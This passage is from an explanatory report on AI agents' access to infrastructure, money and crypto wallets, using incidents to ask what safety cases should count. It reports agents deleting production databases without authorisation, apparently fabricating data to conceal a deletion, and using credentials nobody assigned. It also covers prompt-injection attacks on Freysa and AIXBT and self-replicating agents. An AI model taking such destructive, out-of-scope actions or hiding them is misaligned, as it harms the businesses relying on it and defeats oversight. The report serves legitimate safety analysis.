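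Lemkin recovered the data manually, although the agent had told him that a rollback would not work. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing reports and user data to hide what had happened, according to SFist (2025). The agent's claim to have panicked deserves little weight, because the agent was wrong about the rollback and gave this explanation afterwards, in answer to a question. Nobody has checked the explanation against what happened inside the model.

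Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it should never have been possible. The company then separated the development and production databases. According to its current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published application uses the production one. If an agent ignored the same instruction today, it would normally destroy test data. Replit achieved this by changing what the agent could reach, without having to make the model more obedient.

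### Keys, tokens and scope

Replit's agent got its access from the platform it ran on, but other agents get theirs from an API key or token. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, such as a cloud company's service for renting servers. Each request includes the key or token, a long string of characters that works much like a password. The service checks the string and carries out the request, often with no way to tell whether a person, a script or an agent sent it.

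A token's scope is where it works, such as one project or an entire account, and which operations it permits, such as reading or deleting. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish what an agent's tools make possible from what the user has authorised. For example, a developer who asks an agent to add a web address has authorised only that change, but the agent's token may also allow it to delete the website.

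Developers often give a token more access than the task needs, because too little access causes an error and forces them to start again, while nothing fails if they grant too much. A broad token is also convenient for the next job, so people keep it, sometimes in a file they later forget about.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The best-documented case of 2026 involved a token like this. PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental businesses use to handle reservations, payments and customer records. It lost its production database on 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Its founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day. According to his *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine job in the staging environment.

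The agent found credentials that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. In its written explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

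Nobody had assigned the token to the agent, but the agent could read the file that held it, so this access was reachable. Getting it took hardly any skill. Kinniment and colleagues had rated a similar search as easy even for 2023 models.

The deletion appeared to take the backups too, so Crane restored a three-month-old copy. Customers were arriving to collect cars that Saturday, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company later recovered all of PocketOS's data, because the deletion request had only made the backups look unavailable.

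Crane blames both of his suppliers, Cursor and Railway. Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive actions, but neither these nor the project's own written rules stopped the agent. Railway accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation. Crane also claims that every Railway token had full permissions, and that he would never have stored this one if he had known.

Abdelwahab disputes the claim about tokens. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, for one workspace or for one project, and a project token could be limited to a single environment such as staging. Its login system also let users give outside applications more specific permissions. Crane's token had the broadest scope available. But Abdelwahab acknowledges that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. A writer for The Daily WTF,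 a site about software blunders, created a project token and never got an option to narrow it.

Crane also wanted tokens restricted to particular operations, which Railway's project tokens would not have provided. Changing the domains of a live service presumably takes a token that works in production. Using a project token limited to production would have followed Railway's advice, but that token might still have been able to delete the live volume. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but it probably could not have done the job Crane needed a token for.

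Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already were. The company says it made the change because of the incident (Railway, 2026).

### Permissions inherited from an engineer

An agent that runs under a developer's login does not need to find a token. Alexey Grigorev ran his course platform, DataTalks.Club, on Amazon's cloud service AWS and was using Claude Code to move a second website there. Claude advised him against putting both sites on shared infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware, but he did not think separate setups were worth the trouble or cost. He let the agent use Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy an entire cloud setup.

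In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes how a coding agent ran a Terraform command that destroyed the live network, the services, a database with years of course data, and the recovery snapshots. Fortune (2026) attributes the incident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to mix up real systems and duplicates. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and letting it both prepare and carry out the changes.

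Grigorev had deliberately given the agent the means to alter his cloud setup, so this is a clear case of granted access. The agent showed good judgement when it warned him about the arrangement that made the mistake so damaging, but it still issued a destructive command later in the job.

Amazon had a similar problem with its own coding agent, Kiro, in December 2025, though the parties disagree about the cause. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter in reporting that engineers let Kiro make certain changes and that a 13-hour interruption followed. According to Gizmodo, Kiro hit a problem and chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Kiro's changes normally needed approval from two people, but it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions.

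Amazon called the interruption "user error" and blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions attached to an account). It said the event affected only one service, a cloud cost tracker, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that AI autonomy was not the issue. But a senior employee quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* described this and another outage as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that the other outage affected AWS.

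Amazon is right that the same role could have allowed the same damage with any other tool. Its explanation therefore supports counting granted access in a safety case, whoever is to blame for the outage. The phrase "than expected" also suggests that the people responsible misunderstood what the role allowed, so a safety case based on their expectations would have been wrong too. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

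### What one key can be worth

A key can also give access to something more like money, such as usage credits. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key that METR used to run publicly available AI models. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits, according to METR (2026). The attackers were people from outside the organisation, and METR explicitly distinguishes the theft from hacking by AI agents.

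A METR researcher had been running agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. AI had written much of the application, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login check, which left the server open to the internet for several days. Attackers prompted one of the agents to reveal its key and gave themselves lasting access to the server. METR suspects that they found the server by searching newly registered websites for signs of AI agents.

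The theft averaged nearly $29,000 a day. The total was 120 times the $5,000 that Claude Opus 4.7 failed to increase in its earnings test, and the researcher's agents had held the key all along. However, the model developer had given METR the credits for free, and the attackers may have received much less than this total if they resold them. Although the key could not be used to rent servers or move cash, it could pay for running a model, which is one of the main expenses an agent would face if it had to support itself.

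The case also weakens the reply that people can limit and revoke the access they grant. At the time, nobody could set a spending limit on a key like this one. METR revoked the researcher's access as soon as it understood what had happened, but by then the attackers had been using the key for weeks. Its staff were accustomed to heavy usage and spurious error messages from large tests, and the dashboard did not show everyone when requests were hitting the rate limit. An agent misusing its own key might be even harder to notice, because its requests would come from the expected machine.

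As a precaution, the researcher had no access to unreleased models or confidential material, so the stolen key worked only for public models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

### Why least privilege is hard to keep to

METR had applied the rule of least privilege to its data, but the key had no spending limit. The rule is especially difficult to apply to agents. Zhou and Zhang explain that a user normally states a goal and the agent chooses the steps as it learns more. In their example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records could process them locally or send them to an outside service, but sending them would require permission to disclose them. A developer who doesn't know which plan the agent will choose has to guess which permissions it needs. If the developer grants too few, the agent stops partway through the job.

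Confirmation prompts are supposed to make a broad guess safer by having the agent ask before it uses a risky permission, but they take up the user's time. If an agent runs 200 commands a day and the user needs 15 seconds to read and approve each one, the approvals take 50 minutes a day. If one command in 5,000 would do serious damage, the user will see a dangerous request about once in 25 working days. That helps explain why people pay less attention to the prompts, as Anthropic found with Claude Code, or switch them off.

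Many people also use an agent so that they can do something else in the meantime. In 2026, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message that it had accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox. A confirmation prompt might have prevented the deletion, but only if Baude had been there to answer it.

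A prompt also has to make clear what is at stake. The PocketOS request identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, so a developer who shared the agent's belief that it belonged to staging might well have approved the request. Crane wants services to make a person type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email, so that an agent cannot complete the step alone.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, identifies 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker. According to РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the research, Cyera examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. It recorded actual damage in 137 cases, including 65 in which agents deleted data. The agents almost always had access to a command line or a code repository and did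 not ask for confirmation of dangerous commands. Cyera estimates that requiring human approval for irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases.

Cyera sells data security products, including one for supervising agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The count also doesn't measure how many agents have such permissions, because it omits companies whose agents could delete everything but haven't yet, and companies that did not disclose their accidents.

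Delayed deletion protects data without asking the user to approve anything, but only if it covers all the important data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production system for a test environment in July and destroyed the database. Backups saved only some of the data. A delay also does not stop an agent from publishing private records or, as in METR's case, revealing a key.

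### Errors and misaligned acts

Defenders of the acquisition argument can reply that these agents made mistakes, and that none is known to have been pursuing an aim of its own. The PocketOS agent was trying to fix a credential problem, and Baude's agent reported its own error. A safety case about misalignment addresses a different risk, and mistakes like these are little evidence of how many agents are misaligned. Better models may also make fewer such mistakes.

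This reply is correct about motives, and the number of accidental deletions is a poor basis for estimating how often agents will deliberately cause harm. But the accidents do show what the access permits. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API treated the agent's request like one from any other authenticated program. It would also have deleted the volume if the agent had wanted to ruin PocketOS. Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as what the agent did. In the restated test, those possible effects depend on what the agent has been granted (G) and what lies within its reach (H), neither of which changes with the agent's aims.

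An agent might also do more harm on purpose than by accident with the same access. A misaligned agent could act at the worst moment, or change records slightly over several months so that the backups were wrong too. The PocketOS deletion was obvious by the next morning because the bookings had vanished. But a misaligned agent might have no use for a car rental database, and nothing that happened to PocketOS, Grigorev or Lemkin came close to a catastrophe.

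Some of the fixes would also work against deliberate harm. Replit's separate databases protect live data from an agent in the development environment, whatever its reason for deleting things, as long as it can't reach that data another way. Railway's 48-hour delay works only if somebody notices the deletion in time and the agent's token doesn't also let it empty the bin.

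## Agents with payment cards, budgets and shops to run

Nobody at PocketOS had worked out how much damage its Railway token could do, but a payment card usually comes with a spending limit. If a company gives an agent a card with a $2,000 monthly limit, an assessor can enter $2,000 under money granted, and the bank will decline anything above that, whatever the agent intends. Payment companies are now building similar limits for purchases that agents make alone. But an agent that runs a business can also order on credit, sign contracts and hire people, which a card limit doesn't cover.

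### How an agent comes to pay

Online payment systems are generally designed for a person clicking "buy" on a website they trust. When an agent clicks instead, the shop can't tell whether the customer wanted the purchase or the agent misunderstood. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules, addresses this with signed digital records called mandates. Google announced it in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including PayPal, Mastercard and American Express, according to The Next Web's *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart*.

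AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* covers purchases that an agent makes while the user is away, such as buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The steps are roughly these:

1. The user gives the agent a shopping task. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one listing the acceptable goods and shops and the other limiting the payment.
2. A separate screen, which must not run on a language model, shows the drafts to the user. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs them.
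3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the exact items and price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, which tie the user's permission to that checkout.
5. The company that holds the card details, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the user's limits and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop compares the goods with the user's conditions. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment.

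In the documentation's example, a user allows up to $200 for one pair of limited-edition gold trainers from one shop, and the permission expires after an hour. The agent buys them for $199. If a malicious web page persuaded the agent to try to buy a $900 watch from another seller, the wallet would reject both the amount and the seller.

AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires conventional code to carry out every check, even where a language model handles the rest of the conversation. The documentation assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over an agent, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. A safety argument based on these checks is what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument.

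The limit itself is in the payment mandate. A user can cap a single purchase, restrict the sellers and dates, or set a total budget for repeated purchases. For a budget, the wallet has to keep a running total and check that

amount already spent + amount requested ≤ budget.

Each budget applies to a single mandate, and none of AP2's standard limits caps total spending across mandates, so a user who signs ten mandates with $1,000 budgets has allowed $10,000 of spending. An agent might also use one mandate for two purchases. Preventing this depends partly on the agent's own software, which must not sign a second purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first. AP2 allows wallets and card networks to refuse overlapping purchases but does not require them to.

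Another problem with version 0.2 is that it defines the cap on a purchase as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company's software wrote 20,000 cents and another's read the number as dollars, a $200 limit would become $20,000.

A user would normally cancel a mandate through the application that provides the agent. The documentation recommends that this application let users manage their active mandates, and that mandates expire as soon as the task allows. A shop or wallet can also send a purchase back to the user for approval, and the bank that issued the card can decline it.

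AP2's signed mandates and receipts show what the user approved and what the agent bought, but the specification does not determine who bears a loss and leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others. If an agent buys a poor product within the approved limits, those records would show that the user had authorised the purchase, which may help the shop more than the user.

On 28 April 2026, Google released version 0.2 of its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which added purchases made in the user's absence, according to PPC Land. At the same time, it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops open standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The sample agents in the documentation use imitation payment providers, so no money moves. In *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop*, Google promised to bring AP2 to its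 own products "in the coming months", starting with Gemini Spark. This announcement does not show that customers are using AP2.

### Mastercard's tokens

Mastercard has already processed real purchases by agents. Its scheme, Agent Pay, replaces the card number with a token and shows both the shop and the bank that an agent is involved. In September 2026 a Danske Bank customer asked an agent to book a coffee tasting on a website that Mastercard runs. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Danske Bank complete AI payment* reports that the customer gave explicit consent and confirmed the purchase with a passkey (a login method that replaces a password) before the agent made the booking and paid with the customer's card.

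A version that Mastercard launched with the startup Alchemy lets the agent buy things without asking for that approval each time. According to iProUP's *Mastercard da un nuevo paso para que la IA pueda comprar*, the user sets a spending limit and chooses the permitted shops and product categories in advance, and the token makes it possible to check each purchase against those instructions. The bank can presumably cancel the token as it would a card. It is less clear who would be responsible for losses if an agent misread an instruction or a shop tricked it into buying something. iProUP says the division of responsibility among the user, the agent's developer, the infrastructure provider and the card network has yet to be defined.

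Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June 2026, lets businesses give an agent something close to a corporate card. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* explains that a company issues credentials to its agents and decides what they may buy and how much they may spend. The system enforces those limits when an agent pays and records each transaction. In a pilot in Singapore, an agent used it to buy digital services. Because each business sets its own limit, the scheme has no typical amount that an assessor could apply to agents in general, and The Paypers gives no figure for the pilot.

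These protections apply only to purchases made through the schemes. An agent that types a saved card number into an ordinary website is subject to the card's limit and the bank's usual fraud checks. Some companies give agents one-time virtual card numbers instead, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen number. Mastercard does not support this approach and wants the industry to move to tokens, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Mastercard has a commercial reason to prefer its own product, but a token gives the bank more information about who is spending the money.

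### A vending machine and a shop

Andon Labs, the company behind the vending simulation, has also given agents money to run real businesses. In Project Vend, it and Anthropic put an agent in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's office. The two companies later repeated the experiment in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) says the newsroom agent ordered the stock, set the prices and was supposed to make a profit, but people quickly manipulated it. Saporiti, in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence*, refers to the failure of the "socialist" vending machine.

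A spending limit gives little protection when the agent also sets the prices. For example, an agent could spend $500 on snacks, which is within its limit, and then let customers talk it into selling the snacks for $100. It would have lost $400 without making any payment that a bank would question.

Andon Labs gave its next agent, Luna, much more money. Luna manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened on 10 April 2026 and sells books, games, candles and other household items. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Shop! Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. The $100,000 is 20 times what testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 in its four-day earnings test.

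Luna does more than pay for things. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) lists hiring, inventory, pricing and dealing with vendors among its responsibilities, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Luna advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Andon Labs signed the lease and then let the agent "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

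The agent's early mistakes included problems with employees' schedules and large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU. The surplus products included candles (Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026) and toilet seat covers (Shop! Association). If the shop could afford these orders, a payment system would have had no basis for blocking them, since an order for too many candles looks like any other order for candles. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. These reports date from the shop's first weeks, which is too soon to judge the business.

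The lease also gave Luna a shop that it might have struggled to rent for itself. A landlord may be reluctant to rent to a computer program, but a company with a legal identity had already signed. Andon Market's website nevertheless calls the shop "AI-owned" and carries a message signed "Luna, Owner". A supplier who extends credit to Luna is presumably relying on Andon Labs to pay.

Fortune (2026) reports that by June, Andon Labs also had agents running cafés. A lead agent acts as chief executive, and sub-agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without a human deciding anything. Andon Labs has built in protections for the workers that limit the agents' power over them.

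Payment protocols have yet to solve a problem that arises when agents divide up work. Version 0.2 of AP2 leaves out the rules for one agent passing a mandate to another, such as from a lead agent to a purchasing agent. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that small misunderstandings can spread quickly along chains of agents, because each agent may pass on an instruction without questioning it.

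### What a monthly card limit stops

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of a small shop and gives it a card with a $2,000 monthly limit. The agent can also deal with suppliers and hire staff, as Luna can. The table uses invented amounts to show what might happen in one bad month.

| What the agent does | Cost to the company | Effect of the card limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to make a $2,500 card payment | Nothing | The bank declines the payment |
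| Signs a 12-month software contract at $400 a month | $4,800 over the year | None, because each payment is within the limit |
| Orders stock and agrees to pay the invoice in 30 days | $15,000 | None, because the order involves no card payment |
| Sends goods to a customer who promises to pay later and never does | $5,000 | None, because the company is the one waiting for payment |
| Hires an assistant for 30 hours a week at $20 an hour | About $2,600 a month | None, because the company pays wages from its bank account |

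The last four actions cost the company $27,400, including one month of wages, which is nearly 14 times the card limit. The company might be able to cancel some of these commitments, for instance by arguing that the agent had no authority to make them. But it would have to settle that with the supplier or the employee, and blocking the card would not help.

The card's limit also restricts computing power less than it appears to. The agent could use the card to open a cloud account that charges at the end of the month, and then run $10,000 of computing in a week. The bank would decline the bill, but the agent would already have used the computing. For a harm that depends on computing power, the cloud provider's limit therefore matters more than the card's. A company could avoid the problem by allowing only prepaid accounts or by blocking card payments to cloud providers.

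If the $2,000 limit resets on the first of the month, the agent can spend $2,000 on 31 January and another $2,000 the next day. A company with 500 such agents lets them spend up to $1 million a month in total. A shared fault could lead all of them to pay the same fraudulent seller without any card exceeding its limit. A cap on the agents' combined spending would reduce that risk.

In the restated test, the card limit gives a reliable figure for one part of G but not for A, because A also depends on the company's name. Suppliers routinely deliver goods on credit to an established business, but few would give credit to an unknown program with $2,000.

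### The case for payment limits

A payment card with a spending limit is probably the easiest kind of granted access to include in a safety case, because an assessor can read the limit from the account settings.

The limit also works independently of the model. Lemkin's instruction to Replit's agent worked only if the agent obeyed it, whereas a card limit is enforced by a bank, which has its own reasons to prevent improper payments. AP2's documentation claims that its limits would strictly bound the financial harm even if an attacker took over the agent. That seems right for a single mandate, as long as the checks work as intended.

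Payments also leave a record that is partly outside the deployer's own systems. A company with gaps in its logs, as Anthropic had on its sensitive cluster, will still receive a card statement. It may also be able to return the goods or dispute the charge. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or executing a financial trade, need stricter safeguards than reversible ones. Many card purchases are easier to undo than either.

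These controls work only if the agent cannot change the limit. In one arrangement that AP2 permits, the company providing the agent signs mandates with its own key and must ensure that the agent cannot access it. An agent that obtained the key could sign a mandate with any limit, although the bank might still decline the payment. Agents in 2026 often found and used credentials that nobody had assigned to them, so an assessor should check where the key is stored as well as the limit in the mandate.

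Companies that use payment limits can also withhold the other powers in the table from an agent. They can require a person to sign contracts, approve new suppliers and make job offers, as many already do for junior employees. This would remove most of the $27,400, but the company has to set up these requirements itself because a card network's controls cover only payments. Andon Labs left hiring and purchasing to Luna because it wanted to find out how an agent would run a business.

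### How much agents spend

Agents seem to spend very little so far. On Mastercard's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, chief executive Michael Miebach said the market was in its "early days" and the numbers were not yet significant overall, though The Paypers also reports that they were rising every week. Mastercard has an interest in promoting this market, so its admission that volumes are small is more believable. It expected holiday shopping to speed up adoption. Several of the purchases it has publicised are demonstrations with a single customer, such as the coffee tasting in Denmark.

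Shoppers may also be reluctant. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the two companies are competing to shape these payments while many consumers remain wary of giving an agent the final say. *Mastercard Helps Danske Bank With Denmark-First Agentic Transaction*, a PYMNTS article, quotes PYMNTS's chief executive, Karen Webster, as saying that people have become less interested in delegating purchases even as they use AI more. She gave no figures for the decline.

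The large figures quoted for agent commerce are projections. The Next Web cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that agents could account for a $5 trillion market by 2030. Vadim Drozd, who runs the payment infrastructure company FinteqHub, told The Paypers that agents could make 5 per cent of payments by 2027, mostly small and routine ones. His company could benefit from such growth. If he is right that most of the payments will be small, each agent would need only a low spending limit, and the risk would come mainly from many agents acting at once.

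Even accurate figures from the card networks would leave out some of what agents spend. A network may not recognise an agent that uses a saved card on an ordinary website, although Mastercard now sells a tool for assessing transactions by any AI agent. Stock that an agent orders on credit would appear in the figures only if somebody later paid the invoice by card, and the wages of people it hires would probably never appear.

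## Crypto agents given wallets and treasuries

A bank or card network can refuse a card payment. Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin are digital money designed to work without any such institution. Thousands of computers keep copies of a shared record called a blockchain, and they add any transfer with a valid signature, whether a person or a program made it. An agent can therefore hold and spend cryptocurrency without passing an identity check. Since 2024, several people have given AI agents crypto wallets, and strangers have added money to some of them.

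### What it means to control a wallet

The blockchain records how much money belongs to each address, and a crypto wallet stores a private key, a long secret number used to sign payments from an address. A recovery phrase, usually a list of ordinary words, can regenerate the key. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* explains that anyone who has the phrase can spend the money without touching the owner's device. Whether a person can override an agent that has a wallet depends on who else has the key and what a payment requires besides the key.

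In the simplest arrangement, the agent's software reads its account's private key from a file. Xia, Li and colleagues explain in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) that a single private key controls an ordinary account on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. The person who runs the agent's server can copy that key and override the agent by moving the money to another address, and so can a thief who finds the file. Nobody can cancel the key, so if two people have it, whoever moves the money first gets it.

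The agent can also generate and keep its key in sealed hardware, an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), nobody can then extract the key or sign in the agent's place, including the person who deployed it. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) points out that everyone still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The owner can presumably switch the machine off, which stops the spending but may leave the money permanently inaccessible.

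A shared-approval wallet requires signatures from several keys, and control of the money depends on how many keys there are and how many must sign. If a payment needs two of three keys, and the agent and two managers hold one each, the managers can move the money without the agent, but the agent can't spend without one of them. If the wallet has only two keys and needs both, a manager with one of them can block the agent's payments but can't get the money back without the agent's signature.

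The last arrangement uses a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can hold money and release it according to fixed rules. The deployer keeps the main key and gives the agent another with a spending limit and an expiry date. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends adding approved recipients, emergency revocation and human approval above a set amount. The deployer can override the agent if the contract provides for it. But usually nobody can change a contract's code once it is on the blockchain, so a deployer who forgets to include revocation usually can't add it later.

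A well-written smart-contract account can restrict an agent as firmly as a card limit does, but it is less convenient than putting a key in a file. Creating a basic account costs about 18 times the network fee for a simple transfer, and Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents had reached final form.

### Truth Terminal

The best-known crypto agent is Truth Terminal, a bot that posts jokes and musings on X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, built it on the Llama 70b model. On 9 July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the bot had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. In Protos' view, Andreessen knew he was really giving the money to Ayrey. Helm, a journalist at The Information, also says the gift was apparently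 meant to help fund Ayrey's project.

Ayrey kept control throughout. He filtered the bot's replies before posting them, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, and could change its code or shut it down. IQ.wiki, a weaker source, quotes him as writing that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust. The bot probably could not have spent the bitcoin without him.

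In October 2024 somebody else created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, inspired by the bot's posts. The bot endorsed it, and traders bid its market value up to $225 million within days. Ayrey acknowledged that neither he nor the bot had created the coin, contrary to a popular story that the AI had launched it with Andreessen's money. The bot's wallet came to hold 1.93 million GOAT. IQ.wiki puts its crypto holdings at more than $832,000, while CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* values its tokens at over $1 million. Prices were changing quickly, so both figures may have been right on different days.

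Andreessen gave about $50,000, and nearly all the rest came from a token that strangers created and bid up. The bot contributed only its posts, and Ayrey told CIP that he selected among branches of the text it produced. Those posts helped promote GOAT, but nobody can separate the bot's contribution from Ayrey's or the traders'.

By October, the bot's holdings were worth about 17 times the $50,000 an assessor would have recorded in July, although nobody responsible for the bot had granted it anything more. Assessors therefore need to check an agent's holdings while it runs, which is easy if they know its address, because balances on most blockchains are public. It is also worth checking who makes the sales. Ayrey, not the bot, later sold the bot's holdings of another joke coin, Fartcoin, privately and on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly", according to Jakobson in *Truth Terminal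 Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*.

### Freysa

Freysa, which opened on 22 November 2024, was a game in which people tried to talk an agent into giving away money. The agent had a prize pool, a tool for releasing it and instructions never to do so. Players paid to send it messages, and The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* reports that 70 per cent of their fees went into the pool. The first message cost $10, and each later message cost 0.78 per cent more than the one before.

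According to Willison in *0xfreysa/agent*, the game ended after 195 people had sent 482 messages, the last of which cost $444.36. The prize was $47,316.05. Under the published formula, 482 messages would have cost about $53,000 in total and added about $37,000 to the prize pool. The other $10,000 or so presumably came from a starting sum or a rise in the price of ether, the Ethereum currency players paid in.

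According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, the winner convinced Freysa that the function for releasing the prize also accepted incoming money, rather than arguing that the agent should break its rule. The winner then offered a $100 donation. Freysa called the function to accept it and paid out the whole pool.

Players had supplied most of the money by paying for a chance to win it. The agent attracted those payments, but its operators had designed the game and set the prices, so the agent had hardly built a business. Anyone could read the agent's instructions and source code, which made the attack easier than it would be against most companies' agents.

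Freysa refused 481 of 482 attempts and still lost everything. The players didn't need to succeed often, because a failed attempt cost them only the fee and they could learn from each other's failures. A smart contract that required a person's approval would have stopped the payment however confused the agent was, but it would also have defeated the purpose of the game.

### AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde

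In March 2025 a thief got into the control panel of AIXBT, a popular agent, and made it send about $100,000 of its ether to the thief's address. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) calls this a command injection attack. The control panel was there for people to direct the agent, so the thief did not have to mislead AIXBT the way Freysa's winner misled Freysa. Making the model harder to fool would probably not have helped. A thief could steal any control that lets an operator override an agent, which is one reason developers put keys in sealed hardware.

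The AI agent Lobstar Wilde traded cryptocurrency and handed out small sums on X. In February 2026 a user asked it for help with his uncle's medical treatment and, without having been attacked, the agent sent him its entire holding of a joke cryptocurrency, about 52 million tokens.

Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, values the transfer at roughly $250,000 at the time, while a revised version of Marino and Juels' paper gives $450,000. Marino and Juels also write that the agent meant to give $100. If it sent 1,000 times as many tokens as it intended, as Sikder reports, the transfer would have been worth about $100,000, which matches neither figure. Marino and Juels add that the accident raised the price of SOL, a major cryptocurrency, by 32 per cent. A transfer of that size could hardly have moved SOL that much, so they probably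 mean the agent's own token.

The cause is also uncertain. A factor of 1,000 suggests a misplaced decimal point, but The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) reports that a crash had erased the agent's memory of its balance, so it mistook everything it owned for a recent purchase. If that is right, the agent could still spend all its money after losing track of how much it had. A limit on each payment would have prevented the loss under either explanation. The agent continued to give people tokens for completing tasks.

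### Agents that are supposed to fund themselves

None of these agents had to cover its own costs. In 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced that he had created the first AI to finance its own existence, improve itself and replicate without human intervention. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* describes his system, Conway Terminal, which gives agents tools to act online and pay for services in cryptocurrency. The article gives no earnings figures for any agent.

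Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that putting more distance between people and AI was bad for the world. He also pointed out that Conway's supposedly sovereign agents run on models from centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies employ people to train and operate the models, and can refuse to serve an agent however much money it has. Human freelancers also pay for services such as electricity, but an agent depends on its model more completely, because it can do nothing without one.

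Spore.fun, which began in 2024, gave its developers an even smaller role. Its agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, launch tokens to pay their costs, and create successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites a study of the project that recorded both survival and extinction under market pressure. Selling a new token may keep an agent running for a while, but the buyers are often speculating on the agent's fame, so this income resembles Truth Terminal's more than payment for work.

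| Agent | Given | Came from other people's payments or trading | Earned by its own work | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | About $50,000 in bitcoin | Tokens worth roughly $0.8 million to over $1 million at quoted prices | Promotion through posts that Ayrey selected | Ayrey |
| Freysa | A prize pool and a tool to release it | 70 per cent of players' fees | Nothing apart from those fees | Presumably the game's operators |
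| AIXBT | A wallet | Unclear | Unclear | Anyone with access to the control panel |
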